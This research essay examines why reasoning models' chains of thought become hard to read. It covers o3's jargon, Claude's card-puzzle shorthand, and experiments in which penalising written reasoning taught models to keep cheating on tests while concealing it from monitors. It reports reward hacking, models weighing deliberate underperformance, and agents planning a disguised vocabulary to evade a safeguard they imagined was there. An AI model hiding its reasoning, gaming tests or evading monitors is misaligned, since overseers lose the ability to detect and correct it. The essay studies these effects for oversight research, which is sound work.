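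Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that developers cannot make frontier models' reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. The theorem doesn't establish that, because LD covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Imagine a problem with one right answer and one wrong one, which people get right 60% of the time. A model writes exactly the reasoning that people would write, but whatever it writes, it then answers correctly 99% of the time. Its drift is

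0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.01) ≈ 1.18

The drift is about 3.01 at 99.99% accuracy and rises without limit as accuracy increases further, although every word of the reasoning is still plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that if a model attached right answers to the mistaken reasoning people usually produce, the reasoning would have changed its meaning. But a model could instead write, in plain English, the correct reasoning that a few people would have produced. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language is more direct evidence that making reasoning readable reduces performance, though the reduction was slight.

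The third possibility is that the model develops a private language that works better than English, perhaps because each token carries more information. This is a form of encoded reasoning, which relies on a private convention and looks strange to a reader. It differs from drift because the new language itself raises the reward. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment suggesting that this is at least feasible, in which prompting alone got models to compress text into a form that people could not read but models could still use. 1a3orn expects words that carry reasoning to follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, which relates a word's frequency to its frequency rank and holds in human languages. However, random typing produces a similar curve, so a match would be weak evidence that the words carry reasoning.

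Finally, the model may be hiding something, either through selected opacity or by deliberate choice at run time. 1a3orn doubts this explanation as long as developers do not adjust a model's behaviour based on what its chain of thought contains, because training then has no obvious way to teach hiding.

The other two causes on 1a3orn's list are less relevant to hiding, but they could explain some unreadable text. A model stuck in a repetitive line of thought might produce filler until the old pattern is far enough back that it no longer strongly influences what the model writes, which 1a3orn calls a context refresh. Two learned habits might also conflict on an unusual question and produce confused text.

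The table combines 1a3orn's predictions with others that follow from how each explanation works.

| Explanation | Effect of removing the text | Effect of paraphrasing it in plain language | Consistent meaning across contexts | Concentration on penalised subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover tokens | Little or no loss of accuracy | Little or no loss | No | No |
| Drift into shorthand | Loss, if the text carries reasoning | Little loss, if the paraphraser understands the shorthand | Mostly, though meanings shift during training | No |
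| More efficient private language | Large loss | Loss at the same length, even if the paraphrase is accurate | Yes | No |
| Hiding | Loss mainly in the hidden behaviour | Hidden behaviour suffers if the paraphrase misses the disguised meaning | Yes, for the model | Yes |

Removing the text is a weaker test than it looks, because even meaningless filler can improve accuracy. Paraphrasing keeps some text in place, but it depends on a paraphraser that understands the original. A later section covers measures based on paraphrase. The last column is the most useful for separating hiding from the other explanations. However, a subject that training penalises may also be unusual or difficult, and models may write strangely about it for that reason.

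The cause of a habit can also change over time. 1a3orn suggests that strange tokens might start as leftovers, spread because they happen to refresh the context, and end up carrying real reasoning. Similarly, if a developer began to penalise what a monitor flagged, any shorthand that the monitor could not read would get more reward than plain text, so opacity that arose by accident would spread by selection.

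### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, is one of the best-known examples. nostalgebraist considers its reasoning a different kind of text from R1's jumbled tokens. On science questions, o3's reasoning typically starts out odd but understandable, then soon fills with words such as "vantage", "parted" and "illusions". OpenAI runs o3 itself, so mistakes by an outside host are an unlikely cause.

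Some of o3's odd words have a clear meaning. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed several of them through part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Early on, o3 rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to whatever might be grading or observing it from outside the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts by hand to notice the change. o3 also used "Redwood", from the name of an AI safety organisation, in various ways, most of them related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

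These words fit well with a drift into shorthand, since each has a roughly consistent meaning that shifted during training. They don't conceal much, although most are about oversight, which might suggest hiding. A reader who knows that "watchers" are graders or monitors can fairly easily follow passages about them, such as one where o3 considers giving poor answers on purpose and remarks that it must "appear plausible to watchers".

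Other words are harder to explain as reasoning. o3 sometimes repeats "disclaim", "vantage" or "overshadows" ten or more times in a passage. After one such passage, it writes "Ok I'm going insane" and then returns to the task. 1a3orn suggests that the repetition may refresh the context, though leftover tokens would also explain it. GPT-5's reasoning contains long rows of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay noticed that nearly every block had exactly 16 dots, so the dots probably weren't a count of anything.

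If a model used strange words to hide its reasoning, we would expect more of them where a human is likely to be checking. On science puzzles, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning as in ordinary human text. On alignment puzzles, which test whether the model will misbehave, it was 6,943 times as common. This is good evidence that o3 did not use the word to conceal misbehaviour, though it doesn't show what the word was for.

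The forum essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes o3's strange language to contradictory optimization pressures and speculates that the discovery alarmed OpenAI. A reply to the essay calls this implausible. OpenAI had written in September 2024 that it could not train policy compliance into the chain of thought if it wanted to use the chain of thought for monitoring, and in December 2024 that it avoided putting direct pressure on the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The reply also distinguishes how readable reasoning is from how well it can be monitored. In tests by Guan and colleagues, o3 was about as monitorable as o4-mini, and at maximum reasoning effort it was more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning was much easier to read. If training had taught o3 to hide its reasoning from monitors, we would expect it to be less monitorable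 than it was in these tests.

According to the same reply, Schoen, who works at Apollo Research and has seen o3's reasoning at several stages of training, suspects that safety fine-tuning was the most likely cause of the model's least legible reasoning. OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* reports that the fine-tuning stage supervises the chain of thought as well as the output. The model therefore learns to imitate particular reasoning, even if no reward depends on that reasoning later.

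This stage plausibly made the repetition worse. It cannot have produced all the odd vocabulary, because "watchers" and "scoreboard" were already spreading beforehand. Comparing one model before and after also cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effects of anything else OpenAI changed in between. For example, a flaw in the reinforcement learning might have left o3 prone to repetition, and the fine-tuning might only have brought it out.

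Even if Schoen is right, the opacity could still be incidental, because the model would have picked it up by imitating examples of careful reasoning rather than by being rewarded for getting past a monitor. The opacity would be closer to selected if someone had chosen those examples because a reader found nothing objectionable in them.

The published results don't show whether safety training also taught o3 to leave things out. In a test where the model could falsify logs, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples late in reinforcement learning to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI notes that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. In another test, where a high score would block the model's deployment, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to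 54.5%, so if o3 did learn to leave out this reasoning, it did not do so in every test.

### Claude's card-game jargon

The largest recent Claude models have developed their own jargon, although Claude's reasoning had a reputation for clarity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. In a few training environments, when the reasoning ran very long, the model began to use invented terms, unusual punctuation and emojis. It typically returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

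The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most of the long attempts started in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. The extract that Anthropic printed is a dense chain of card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skulls, with a German swear word and a long "AARGH". In the parts that can be worked out, "celled" seems to mean that a card has gone to a temporary holding space, "dig" seems to mean uncovering a buried card, and the skulls seem to mark dead ends. These meanings look stable within the extract, which suggests shorthand more than leftover tokens, although the runs of three or four skulls may still be leftovers. It is harder to tell whether the shorthand was also more efficient than English. Paraphrasing it and letting the model continue would help to answer that.

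Very little of this looks like hiding. The model has no obvious misconduct to conceal in a card puzzle, and the jargon was worst in long attempts, where shorthand saves the most words. A similar style appears in text written for users, where concealment would make no sense. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. People have built "Claudish-to-English" translators to make such text readable.

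Selection could still have played a part, because Anthropic discloses that technical errors exposed the chain of thought to supervision in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes. 1a3orn dismissed hiding mainly because developers did not adjust models according to their reasoning, which was not entirely true here. Such supervision could also push the text towards ordinary, presentable English, so readable reasoning does not prove that training did not shape it. In the card puzzle, though, a monitor's objections probably didn't matter much.

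The released Mythos 5 model's reasoning is denser and more telegraphic than that of earlier Claude models, and on rare occasions it is almost completely illegible. This has not necessarily made it harder for other models to read. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 maths and physics questions with known solution paths and had a language model check whether the reasoning mentioned one of those paths. The checking model found one about as often as it did for other recent Claude models.

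One incident in the same document does look like deliberate disguise. Several copies of Mythos 5 working on maths problems were accidentally given the same directory and shared resources, and they began to shut down one another's processes. Some of them wrongly concluded that a safeguard was scanning their reasoning for keywords and killing their processes in response, so they decided to adopt what they called a "disguised vocabulary". No such safeguard was at work, and Anthropic observed only one episode of this kind. In late 2025 Schulz knew of no model that had encoded its reasoning without being told or trained to. This episode comes close to a counterexample, depending on how far the agents carried out the plan and how unreadable the result was.

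Mythos 5 also has considerable control over what it writes while it reasons, though no more than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models to follow rules such as avoiding certain words in their chain of thought, Mythos 5 complied 64% of the time, Mythos Preview 78%, and Claude Opus 4.8 30%. The 13 models in OpenAI's earlier study never got above 15.4%, but the comparison is rough because results depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, ranks it among the most capable models the company has tested at this kind of control, and treats that as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Inability is therefore no longer a strong reason to rule out deliberate hiding in models like these.

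## What happens when the written reasoning is penalised?

Developers could lower a model's reward whenever a monitor catches it planning to cheat. Baker and colleagues tried this at OpenAI. The model cheated less, but the monitor missed nearly all the cheating that remained. Researchers have since found similar effects in smaller models, sometimes on tasks where they had applied no penalty.

### How a penalty selects for silence

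In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at coding tasks. It cheats and states this in its chain of thought in 40 attempts, cheats without stating it in 2, and works honestly in 58. A monitor flags every stated cheat and nothing else, so it catches 40 of the 42 cheats, or 95%. If the developers discard the flagged attempts, 60 remain, including the 2 unstated cheats. The cheating rate has fallen from 42% to about 3%, but the monitor detects none of the remaining cheats.

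So far nothing has taught the model to hide, since both unstated cheats were there at the start. But suppose that training continues, that unstated cheats always earn the reward, and that honest attempts earn it half the time. If each round makes every kind of attempt more common in proportion to the reward it earned, the odds of a hidden cheat against an honest attempt after k rounds are

odds = (2 / 58) × (1 / 0.5)^k

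The odds double each round, and the hidden share rises from 3.3% to 6.5%, 12% and 22%. The table compares this with a run that has no penalty, where stated cheats also earn the reward every time.

| Round | Honest, with penalty | Hidden cheats, with penalty | Honest, no penalty | Stated cheats, no penalty | Hidden cheats, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 96.7% | 3.3% | 58.0% | 40.0% | 2.0% |
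| 1 | 93.5% | 6.5% | 40.8% | 56.3% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 87.9% | 12.1% | 25.7% | 70.8% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 14.7% | 81.2% | 4.1% |

After three rounds, the penalised model cheats in only 22% of attempts, compared with 85% for the unpenalised model. But the monitor catches none of the penalised model's cheats, and hidden cheats are about five times as common as in the unpenalised model. Without the penalty, hidden and stated cheats grow at the same rate, so the monitor still catches 95% of them.

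Hidden cheats spread faster when honest attempts succeed less often. If honest attempts always succeeded, hidden cheats would have no advantage and their share would stay at 3.3%. If honest attempts succeeded one time in ten, the odds of a hidden cheat would grow tenfold each round, and hidden cheats would make up 78% of attempts after two rounds. Real training is more complicated, partly because a model gets better at honest work as it practises.

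### OpenAI's coding experiments

Baker and colleagues ran two experiments that are easy to confuse. In the first, while OpenAI's most advanced model of the time was training on coding tasks, the weaker GPT-4o checked its attempts for cheating. GPT-4o's verdicts did not affect the reward. Two hacks had spread to nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made tests skip themselves. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, so they could measure how many GPT-4o had caught. It caught 95% of these hacks when it saw the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions.

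Showing the monitor the reasoning helped it catch more hacks and only slightly raised the share of false alarms. Of the attempts it flagged, 77% contained one of the two hacks when it could see the reasoning, compared with 81% when it could not. Some of the other flagged attempts probably involved other kinds of cheating. However, both hacks were crude and very common, so the monitor may catch fewer than 95% of subtler ones. Baker and colleagues also found their monitors less effective against simple tricks that exploit a reward model's tendency to score certain formats or phrases highly.

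The second experiment introduced the penalty, using a less advanced model and tasks that made cheating easy to measure. The model had to change a small codebase so that failing tests would pass. It was instructed not to edit the tests, but nothing prevented it. An attempt counted as cheating if all the tests passed but at least one failed once the researchers undid the model's changes to them. This measure gives only a lower bound on cheating because it misses other exploits, such as writing the expected answers into the code. This time GPT-4o read only the chain of thought.

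Without a penalty, the model cheated more and more as training went on, and by the halfway point the monitor caught almost all of it. The monitor hadn't changed, but its catch rate improved because the model increasingly wrote down what it was about to do. OpenAI has since suggested that the model was this open because training never punished anything in the chain of thought, and because writing out a plan to skip the tests is useful to a model that is about to skip them.

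The penalised model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. Throughout training it produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised model, and it cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's catch rate fell to nearly zero. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) concludes that the penalty doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour.

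In OpenAI's pair of published examples, the unpenalised model writes that it can skip all the tests by defining a function that always skips, and then defines it. The penalised model's reasoning reads like ordinary debugging. It works through why a counter might be going up too early and what the test expects, and then the model deletes the check from the test. The last line of the reasoning does hint at changing the test, proposing a fix "or test adapted to behavior". A stricter monitor might have flagged that line, and anyone who looked at the edit itself would easily have seen the deletion.

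Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in open models, where probes on the activations could still detect the hacking.

### Filtering attempts instead of training on them

Developers can discard flagged attempts without training on the monitor's verdicts. In this procedure, called rejection sampling, they let the finished model try a task repeatedly and use the first attempt that passes. This is like stopping after the first step of the invented example, which leaves 2 cheats in 60 attempts. Baker and colleagues also distinguish filtering, which leaves the ratio of undetected cheating to honest work unchanged, from reinforcement learning, which can change it.

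They tested both models this way, allowing up to 32 attempts per task. Early in training, the penalised model produced more genuine solutions, and its accepted attempts contained no more cheating than the unpenalised model's. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalised model's accepted attempts but stayed low among the unpenalised model's.

By the middle of training, filtering often left the unpenalised model without a single acceptable attempt in 32. If each attempt had a 2% chance of passing the monitor, all 32 would fail on about half the tasks, since 0.98³² is roughly 0.52. Filtering made almost no difference to the penalised model, because the monitor hardly ever flagged its attempts.

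To keep the early gain, developers would have to stop applying the penalty before the hiding starts. Baker and colleagues could have done so because they had a measure of cheating that didn't depend on the monitor. Developers usually have no such measure, so they can't tell whether a model has stopped cheating or has only stopped writing about it. OpenAI therefore advises against strong pressure on the chain of thought of frontier models and urges extreme caution even with light pressure. Developers who want to show users presentable reasoning can have a second model summarise or clean it up, leaving the original unchanged.

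The forum essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* includes a related argument from Matt MacDermott about whole models. In his example, developers have 1,000 ways of training a model, of which 100 produce a well-behaved one, and a test that is right 90% of the time. If they train all 1,000 and keep those that pass, they keep 90 good models and 90 bad ones, which raises the chance of a good one from 10% to 50%. If they instead put the test into the training reward and it is easy to get around, every model passes and the chance is back to 10%. The conclusion depends on how easy the test is to get around, and the example simply assumes that it is easy.

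### What the unpenalised run establishes

A monitor can catch nothing even when hiding has not spread, as Zhou and Tao's results showed. In the invented example, the catch rate dropped from 95% to zero as soon as the flagged attempts were gone, before any hidden cheat had become more common. The two remaining cheats were incidental, since they would have been there without the penalty. Selected opacity is the difference between how often the model cheats unseen and how often it does so in an otherwise identical run where evading the monitor earned nothing. After three rounds, those rates are 21.6% and 4.1%.

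OpenAI's experiment passes this test fairly comfortably. Late in training, the monitor caught almost all the cheating by the unpenalised model, which trained on the same tasks, but missed a good deal of the penalised model's. The filtering results are consistent with this. If the penalty had only removed cheats that were stated in the reasoning, the two models' accepted attempts should have contained similar amounts of cheating throughout training, but they did so only for the first quarter.

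The control run has to match in everything except the penalty on written reasoning, because other features of training can also create a mismatch between what a model writes and what it does. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to reproduce earlier reward-hacking results with open models. Some training runs included a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when a model's text departs from what the original model would have written. With that penalty, models learned to hack while their chains of thought described a real attempt to solve the problem. The original model presumably wrote about solving problems, so the KL penalty would preserve that kind of text even after the behaviour had changed.

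This text is incidentally opaque by the counterfactual test, because no reader's objection affected the reward, but it looks just like the text from OpenAI's penalised model. Anyone who had added a monitor to such a run and compared it with a run without a KL penalty would have blamed the monitor for all of the opacity.

### Would a better monitor have prevented it?

The monitor in the penalty experiment could not see the model's actions. Baker and colleagues chose this design to study pressure on the reasoning by itself, and they acknowledge that a monitor that saw the actions would have caught such simple hacks. In a comment discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy argues that the design made hiding the easiest way to avoid the penalty, because the model had to change only its written reasoning. If the monitor had also seen the model's actions, honest work might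 have been easier than disguising both.

The earlier arithmetic can make this more precise. Let c be the chance that the monitor flags a cheat that the reasoning doesn't mention, and s the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. Hidden cheats then earn the reward with probability 1 − c, and they spread if

1 − c > s

In the original example, the monitor caught no hidden cheats (c = 0) and honest attempts succeeded half the time (s = 0.5). Suppose the monitor could also see the actions and caught 60% of hidden cheats, the rate GPT-4o achieved from actions alone in OpenAI's other experiment. Hidden cheats would then earn the reward 40% of the time and honest attempts 50%, so hidden cheats would become rarer. They would still become more common on tasks where honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time. Levy's objection is therefore strongest for tasks the model can already do.

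There is some evidence that a second monitor helps. According to the same essay, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant flaws in code without being noticed. When the only monitor read just the finished code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When the only monitor read both the reasoning and the code, the model used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the flaw was harmless. When it faced both monitors, it could not use its reasoning to do better without alerting the monitor that read it. The combination may have worked because persuasion in the reasoning could not affect the monitor that read only the code.

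This result is also weak evidence against Levy, because seeing everything didn't protect the single monitor. But the training rewarded sabotage directly, so the model lacked the honest alternative that a coding model normally has.

Penalties can also work reasonably well. In one open-source coding environment, they reduced reward hacking more than screening flagged attempts out of training did, across monitors of differing accuracy. With less accurate monitors, however, penalties harmed the model's coding more than screening did, and in some cases the model learned to exploit the monitor's flaws. I think the evidence shows that penalties can produce hiding, but not that they always do. When they do, the monitor used in the reward is the wrong tool for detecting it.

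The other main limit of OpenAI's experiment is that the hacks needed very little thought. A model can delete a check from a test without planning it in writing. Baker and colleagues accept that complex hacks may be much harder to carry out without readable reasoning, though they expect this protection to weaken as models do more of their reasoning internally. They also think enough training could produce a private language, which would remove the protection altogether.

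*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chain of thought can omit what influenced an answer even when the task is too hard for the model to do without one. They gave models difficult medical cases with and without one fact about the patient, and kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis if it answered immediately. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. Then sex must have contributed to at least (50 − 40) / 50 = 20% of its right answers. By this measure, sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers in the study and another clinical attribute at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

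The researchers applied no penalty, so they had not taught the models to leave out how they used the patient's sex. Their explanation is that a model can need the text for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, and take the patient's sex into account in a single internal step. Similarly, a coding model might need its chain of thought to understand a codebase but not to decide to cheat. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when the monitored property requires many consecutive steps, but they limit this prediction to models whose reasoning has not been under direct optimization pressure.

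### When the model still needs the text

OpenAI's penalised model may have stopped writing about cheating because it could cheat without writing about it. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) point out in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that nobody showed the model needed the suppressed reasoning. A model that depends on the penalised reasoning faces a harder problem, because it couldn't reach the answer without the text.

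Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, using small models and three kinds of task: multiplication, tracking a coin through a series of flips, and answering questions about what the characters in a story believe. Training rewarded correct answers and penalised the use of certain words or symbols that the model would normally need. The monitor was a plain text search for those strings. In successful runs, the models replaced the forbidden strings with others and still solved the tasks.

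In the coin task, the researchers tested whether the replacements carried information. The trained model was right 98% of the time. When they started its reasoning with a fixed coin state written in the model's own code, accuracy fell to 55–56%, barely better than guessing. With the same opening but no state, accuracy stayed at 98%. The model was therefore relying on the information in its replacements, which OpenAI's experiment did not establish.

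Even after much tuning, the model found such a code in only one of three final runs on the coin task within the six hours allowed. It learned faster when the prompt supplied a code or when the researchers mixed ready-made examples into training. Skaf and colleagues cautiously conclude that models rarely stumble on an arbitrary code by themselves. A penalty can only spread variants that already occur occasionally, like the silent attempts in the invented example, which made up two in every hundred from the start.

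In one early experiment, the prompt included an instruction about how to format the answer. The model began to use the same formatting in its reasoning, where it happened to defeat the text search. Training then reinforced the formatting, so an incidental habit became a selected one within a single run. The researchers removed the instruction from later prompts.

Skaf and colleagues call the result steganographic, meaning that the monitor cannot detect the reasoning but the model still needs it. Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning stayed legible. They reserve the term for reasoning done inside text that appears to be about something else, which the coin task did not produce. A person reading the model's working would see it tracking something through a series of flips and could probably guess the code in a minute. By Baker's two-monitor test, the text is illegible to the text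 search but still informative.

I think the objection is right, but the main finding still holds. A penalty taught models to evade the monitor that imposed it while still using their written reasoning. That monitor was about as weak as a monitor can be. It is unclear how far the result extends to a language model that understands what it reads, though the coin runs give some reason to expect that such a monitor would be harder to evade.

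### Hiding on tasks that nobody penalised

In the story task, Skaf and colleagues penalised the model for using one set of characters' names and tested it on stories with names that were not in its training data. The model avoided the new names too, and started using stand-ins for them almost as soon as the penalties began. It is less certain that these stand-ins carried information, because the researchers didn't repeat the insertion test on this task. However, accuracy dipped when the names first disappeared and recovered as the stand-ins spread, which suggests that the stand-ins did carry information.

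Names are a narrow category, and a 2026 experiment tested something broader, whether a model that learns to hide one kind of reward hacking will also hide others. It used two small open models (Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question came with leaked information that the instructions told the model to ignore and the reward encouraged it to use. In the first set, the leak was a grader's scores, which favoured a wrong answer. In the second, it was the user's opinion. The third set contained faulty code that passed a few leaked tests, and in the fourth, choosing an immoral option benefited the user. A language model read the chain of thought and applied a penalty if the reasoning revealed the hack.

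The researchers trained on three of the sets, mixed with 800 ordinary knowledge questions, and tested on the fourth, rotating until each set had been left out once. They repeated the training with four random seeds. In a fifth set, which was never used in training, a user states a false and dangerous medical belief, and the model can either agree or give the correct advice.

On the training tasks, the models took the hack nearly every time, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. In the clearest runs, the models also chose the leaked answer or the one the user favoured on the held-out set and the medical questions, and detection stayed near zero. Some of the reasoning that hid the hack was vague or barely relevant, and some looked like a normal attempt at the question but never mentioned the hint.

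Those curves come from the clearest of the four runs, so they show what can happen but are little evidence of how often it does. The training questions also marked the leaked information with special tags, and a model might have learned a rule about the tags. To check this, the researchers wrote the leaks into the questions as ordinary prose, and the hiding carried over less strongly. With Qwen3-8B, it appeared when the set left out was the code questions or the leaked scores, but not when it was the user's opinions. The results for the immoral options diverged. As in OpenAI's experiment, none of these hacks needed written reasoning, because the model only had to pick the favoured option.

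Training did not reward any model for hiding its reasoning about medicine. The hiding still counts as selected if it would not have appeared in the same run without the penalty, because training reinforced a general habit of hiding, which then appeared on medical questions. Establishing this firmly requires a run with the same rewards for hacking but no penalty, since the KL result shows that models can also learn to hack while writing innocent-looking reasoning, even when nobody monitors it.

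If the effect holds up in larger models, selected opacity will be harder to locate than the coding experiments suggest. It would still concern something the overseer objected to, such as the use of a leaked answer, but it could appear in tasks the overseer never looked at. An evaluator who treated those tasks as an unaffected baseline would then underestimate the penalty's effect. If developers accidentally expose reasoning to a grader in a small part of training, the effects might also spread beyond that part. Skaf and colleagues have a broader version of this worry, that penalising something as trivial as swearing in the chain of thought might teach a habit of concealment that later covers something serious. The medical questions are the closest thing to a test of that so far, and they involved two small models that had already learned to hack.

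## Can hiding be learned when only the output is judged?

OpenAI's answer to the hiding that followed its penalty was to leave the chain of thought alone and train only against monitors that check the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, ICLR 2026) found that this does not always prevent hiding. In small models, penalising something in the output also made it disappear from the reasoning, even though no grader had read the reasoning. This effect is called feedback spillover and has two proposed causes.

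### How the pressure reaches the reasoning

Parametric spillover happens because one network produces both the reasoning and the output. When training adjusts the network's weights to make a revealing output less likely, it changes the same weights that produce the reasoning. If the penalty falls on a single word, training might make that word less likely everywhere.

Conditional spillover could happen even if the reasoning had its own weights. A model writes its output after its reasoning, and if the reasoning mentions a cheat, the output is more likely to mention it too. Reasoning that leaves out the cheat therefore tends to lead to outputs that leave it out, and training rewards or penalizes the whole attempt, including the reasoning, based on the output.

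In an invented example, a model cheats successfully in all of 100 attempts. Its reasoning mentions the cheat in 50 attempts and is bland in the other 50. After candid reasoning, the output conceals the cheat in 10 attempts out of 50, and after bland reasoning in 40 out of 50. Each attempt earns 1 point for the right answer and loses it if the output reveals the cheat. The grader reads the 100 outputs, and half of them earn 1 and half earn 0, so the average is 0.5. The training algorithm then gives each attempt a push of 0.5 upwards or downwards, and applies it to every token, including the reasoning. The totals are

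bland reasoning: 40 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = +15

candid reasoning: 10 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.5 = −15

Bland reasoning becomes more common, although the grader never saw it. The pressure lasts only while the reasoning affects what the output reveals. If the model learned to write a clean output as often after candid reasoning as after bland reasoning, both totals would be zero. The outcome may depend largely on whether the model learns this before its reasoning changes.

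A formula makes it easier to see what to remove. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, the change to the weights after one attempt is roughly

change = (r_task + r_output) × (g_reasoning + g_output)

Here r_task is the reward for a right answer, r_output is the penalty on the output (a negative number), and each g is the change in the weights that would make that part of the text more likely. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and r_output × g_reasoning is the one responsible for conditional spillover. A mitigation called reward targeting deletes it:

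change = r_task × g_reasoning + (r_task + r_output) × g_output

In the example, the reasoning would then be trained only on the task reward, which is the same for every attempt, so neither kind of reasoning would be reinforced. Parametric spillover could still occur because the reasoning and the output come from the same weights. To prevent it, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed using one model to write the reasoning and a separate model to write the output, an arrangement called "mind and face". On its own, this doesn't prevent conditional spillover, because the reasoning model still loses reward when the output reveals something.

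Both causes produce selected opacity by the counterfactual test, because the opacity would not have appeared if getting past the output grader had earned no reward. With conditional spillover, bland reasoning itself earns more reward. With parametric spillover, only the bland output earns more reward, and the reasoning changes along with it. In both cases, a developer who searched the training code for a grader that reads the chain of thought would find none.

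### The first experiments and the objections to them

Some of the same researchers had reported early results in a 2025 research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on puzzles about which objects set off a detector, and penalised the word "detector" in the output. In some runs the word also disappeared from the model's reasoning.

A second task gave the model a grid of zeros and ones and asked for the size of the largest "island" of ones. The model had to submit its answer to a checking program. The researchers had added a random number to the stored answer, so correct solutions always failed, and to pass, the model had to read the answer from the program or tamper with it. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the answer, the phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning and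 accuracy did not fall. The model mostly wrote "answer" instead, which defeats a text search for the penalised phrase but hides little from a human reader.

The researchers therefore replaced the word penalty with a language model that judged whether the output revealed that the model was reading the checking program. The judge saw neither the reasoning nor the command that opened the program. In sample transcripts from early in training, the reasoning stated that the stored answer was 7. Later it just worked through the grid again. In most attempts, the output contained something like a claim that the model could not see the code, in the same turn that the model read it.

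A commenter on the note thought these results did not look very alarming. When the same judge scored the reasoning, the penalty it would have given fell only from about 0.32 to about 0.13, and the pass rate fell from 93.8% to 82.6%. Perhaps rewards that encourage hiding reduce performance too much for the model to be competitive, or perhaps the penalty had reduced the bad behaviour. A reduction in bad behaviour doesn't explain much, though. The model could hardly pass this task without cheating, so cheating must have fallen by about as much as the pass rate, while mentions of it in the reasoning fell by more than half. The researchers also replied that in one run four times as long, the would-be penalty on the reasoning fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%.

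The commenter also objected to the design. The hack was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning. There was only one task of this kind, so the model could have learned a trick specific to it. Cheating was the only way to earn the reward. And the researchers had built the penalty to cause the effect, because they removed the command from the judge's view, which left little to judge except the model's account of what it was doing.

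### More tasks and two mitigations

Drori and colleagues extended the work to three environments. In the first, Qwen3-8B again had to read a randomised answer from a checking program, and was penalised either for writing "verifier" or for revealing the cheat to a language-model judge. In the second, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised for writing the derivative in full. In the third, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose "correct" answers were random, so it could score well only by following a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor had given the answer. It was penalised for mentioning the hint.

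For each environment, they compared training on the task reward alone, with the output penalty added, and with the penalty plus one or both mitigations. Every result is an average over ten runs. To measure spillover, they also applied the output check to the reasoning, but never used that score in training. The figures below are approximate.

| Task and penalty | Reward, penalty only | Detection in reasoning, penalty only | Reward, both mitigations | Detection in reasoning, both mitigations |
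|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program, word penalty | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Checking program, judge | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Polynomials | High | Near 0 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Questions with hints | High | Low | Near 0 | Similar to no penalty |

With the judge, the detection rate was 0.17 without the penalty, so the penalty removed about two-thirds of it and the two mitigations together restored all of it. Together they also removed the spillover from the word penalty and most of the effect in the polynomial task. Either one alone worked less well on the checking-program task. On the questions with hints, the combination kept the hint in the reasoning, but the model earned almost no reward. Each mitigation alone reduced the reward less but also protected the reasoning less. The paper's abstract claims that the method improves both monitorability and task performance over regular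 training, which is fair for two of the three environments.

The polynomial result isn't really evidence of hiding, because a model that doesn't write out the full derivative may just have used another method, such as the product rule, which the prompt demonstrated. The researchers accepted this point when a reader raised it, and they now treat the result as evidence that a penalty on the output can greatly change how a model reasons.

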